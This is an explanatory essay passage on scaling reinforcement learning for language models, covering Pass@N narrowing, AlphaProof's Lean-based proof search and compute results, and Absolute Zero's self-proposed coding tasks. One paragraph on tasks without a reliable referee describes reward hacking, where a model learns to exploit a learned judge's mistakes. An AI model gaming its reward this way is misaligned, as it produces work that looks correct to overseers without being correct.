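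In one of these games, Craftax, a larger network did worse than a smaller one at a certain amount of compute. The program first learned to fight enemies, which was easy and earned rewards. It then learned to enter a dungeon, where the rewards were greater, and stopped fighting. Because it no longer needed both skills at once, the larger network's extra capacity was of little use, and the smaller network had trained on more data for the same compute. According to the study, a single scaling law may not hold for every task. Go rewards only winning, so a Go program never has to give up one source of reward to learn another.

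### Better answers from fewer approaches

A model's average pass rate can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. Researchers check for this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first 40% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 20.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

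Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on several tests, most often in mathematics. Their trained model also used fewer approaches to each problem than the original did in an equal number of attempts, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24. On a planning task that the original model could rarely solve, training raised both success on the first attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same problem. That doesn't prove the approach was new, because the original might have used it if given more attempts.

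Researchers can study the chess models in more detail, because the probability of each possible move is measurable. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also for some wrong moves.

AlphaGo's self-play policy narrowed in a similar way in 2016. AlphaGo Zero's search could try unlikely moves and reject the bad ones before the network learned from them. A language model trained only on the results of whole answers has no such search to filter what it learns from.

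### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, comes much closer to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The equivalent of a board position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes that list. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new position, just as the rules of Go determine whether a move is legal and what position follows.

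A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Each tactic scores −1, so a value of −12 means that about 12 steps remain. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and the value then depends on the part with the longest proof. The tree search can't list every possible tactic, so it samples some from the network and samples more at important points. Training teaches the network to propose the tactics that led to successful proofs and to predict the number of steps.

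AlphaProof has no opponent, and no single starting position leads to every theorem, so it needed a huge supply of problems. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the result even if the statement no longer matched the original problem.

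AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. As it trained, it solved a growing share of unfamiliar problems and needed less search to solve them. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

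DeepMind also gave the finished program more compute for each problem. For the results in the last two rows of the table, AlphaProof generated many variations of each problem and trained on them before trying the original again. KataGo's extra training on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* used a similar idea.

| Compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University competition problems solved |
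|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in compute added between four and five percentage points to the score, over a 360,000-fold range of compute. Of these mathematical results, this one is the most similar to the steady gains in board games, although the method changed halfway through the table. The gains can't continue at that rate forever, since the score can't exceed 100%.

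At the 2024 Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of the five outside geometry, each after two or three days of training on variations of the problem. With a separate program for geometry, DeepMind's system scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With its largest amount of compute, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of number theory problems from past Olympiads but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. An exact simulator and a certain result evidently don't make every kind of problem equally easy to learn.

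### A model that sets its own problems

The problems AlphaProof trained on ultimately came from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model invent its own problems, which gives it something closer to the opponent in self-play. The same model writes short programming tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, such as a program that reverses a word, the input "stone" and the output "enots". The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

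The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.5 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, and 0.875 for one that it gets right once in eight attempts. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn nothing. As the solver improves, old tasks earn less and the proposer has to find harder ones, much as a self-play opponent becomes harder to beat.

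Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in code. Although all the practice tasks were about code, this training raised the general model's average score on maths tests by 10.9 points and the code model's by 15.2. Their best result across maths and coding was 1.8 points above earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. Larger code models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

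These results show that a language model can replace a human problem set for a while, but not that it can do so indefinitely. Comparing the three model sizes measures the benefit of a larger network, not of a longer run. Despite the "zero" in the name, Zhao's models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. A proposer may also never generate some kinds of task, just as KataGo's self-play games rarely contained encircled groups.

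### Tasks without a reliable referee

For most work outside mathematics and code, no program can determine whether an answer is right. Developers can train a second network to judge the answers, but the language model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In Go, a novice-level program learned to beat KataGo, a much stronger program, by exploiting its mistakes in a similar way.

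Using more compute to train a model on mathematics doesn't reliably improve it at other kinds of task, though some people also hope that it will. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same maths problems and found that, on many tests of other kinds, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

Real decisions also often depend on hidden information, but this is a smaller obstacle. Ataraxos (2026) learned by self-play to play Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, and became stronger than the best human players. A Stratego program can't simply search ahead from the current position, because it knows only part of that position. But the game still has exact rules and a definite result, and self-play still provides an opponent that improves, so Ataraxos is little evidence of what would happen without a reliable way to judge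 the result.

Researchers also disagree about whether extra compute should go to pretraining or to learning from experience. Shen and colleagues associate the second view with *Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver and Richard Sutton, and give AlphaZero as its best-known example. They think language models can't yet learn from experience alone, because a model with random weights would almost never produce a right answer to learn from. In Go, by contrast, a game between two random players still has a winner. Even AlphaProof, which Silver helped to develop, began with 300 billion tokens of text and code, followed by 300,000 examples from human proofs.

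The chess experiments support part of each view. Models trained on more human games improved faster during reinforcement learning. But as total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.
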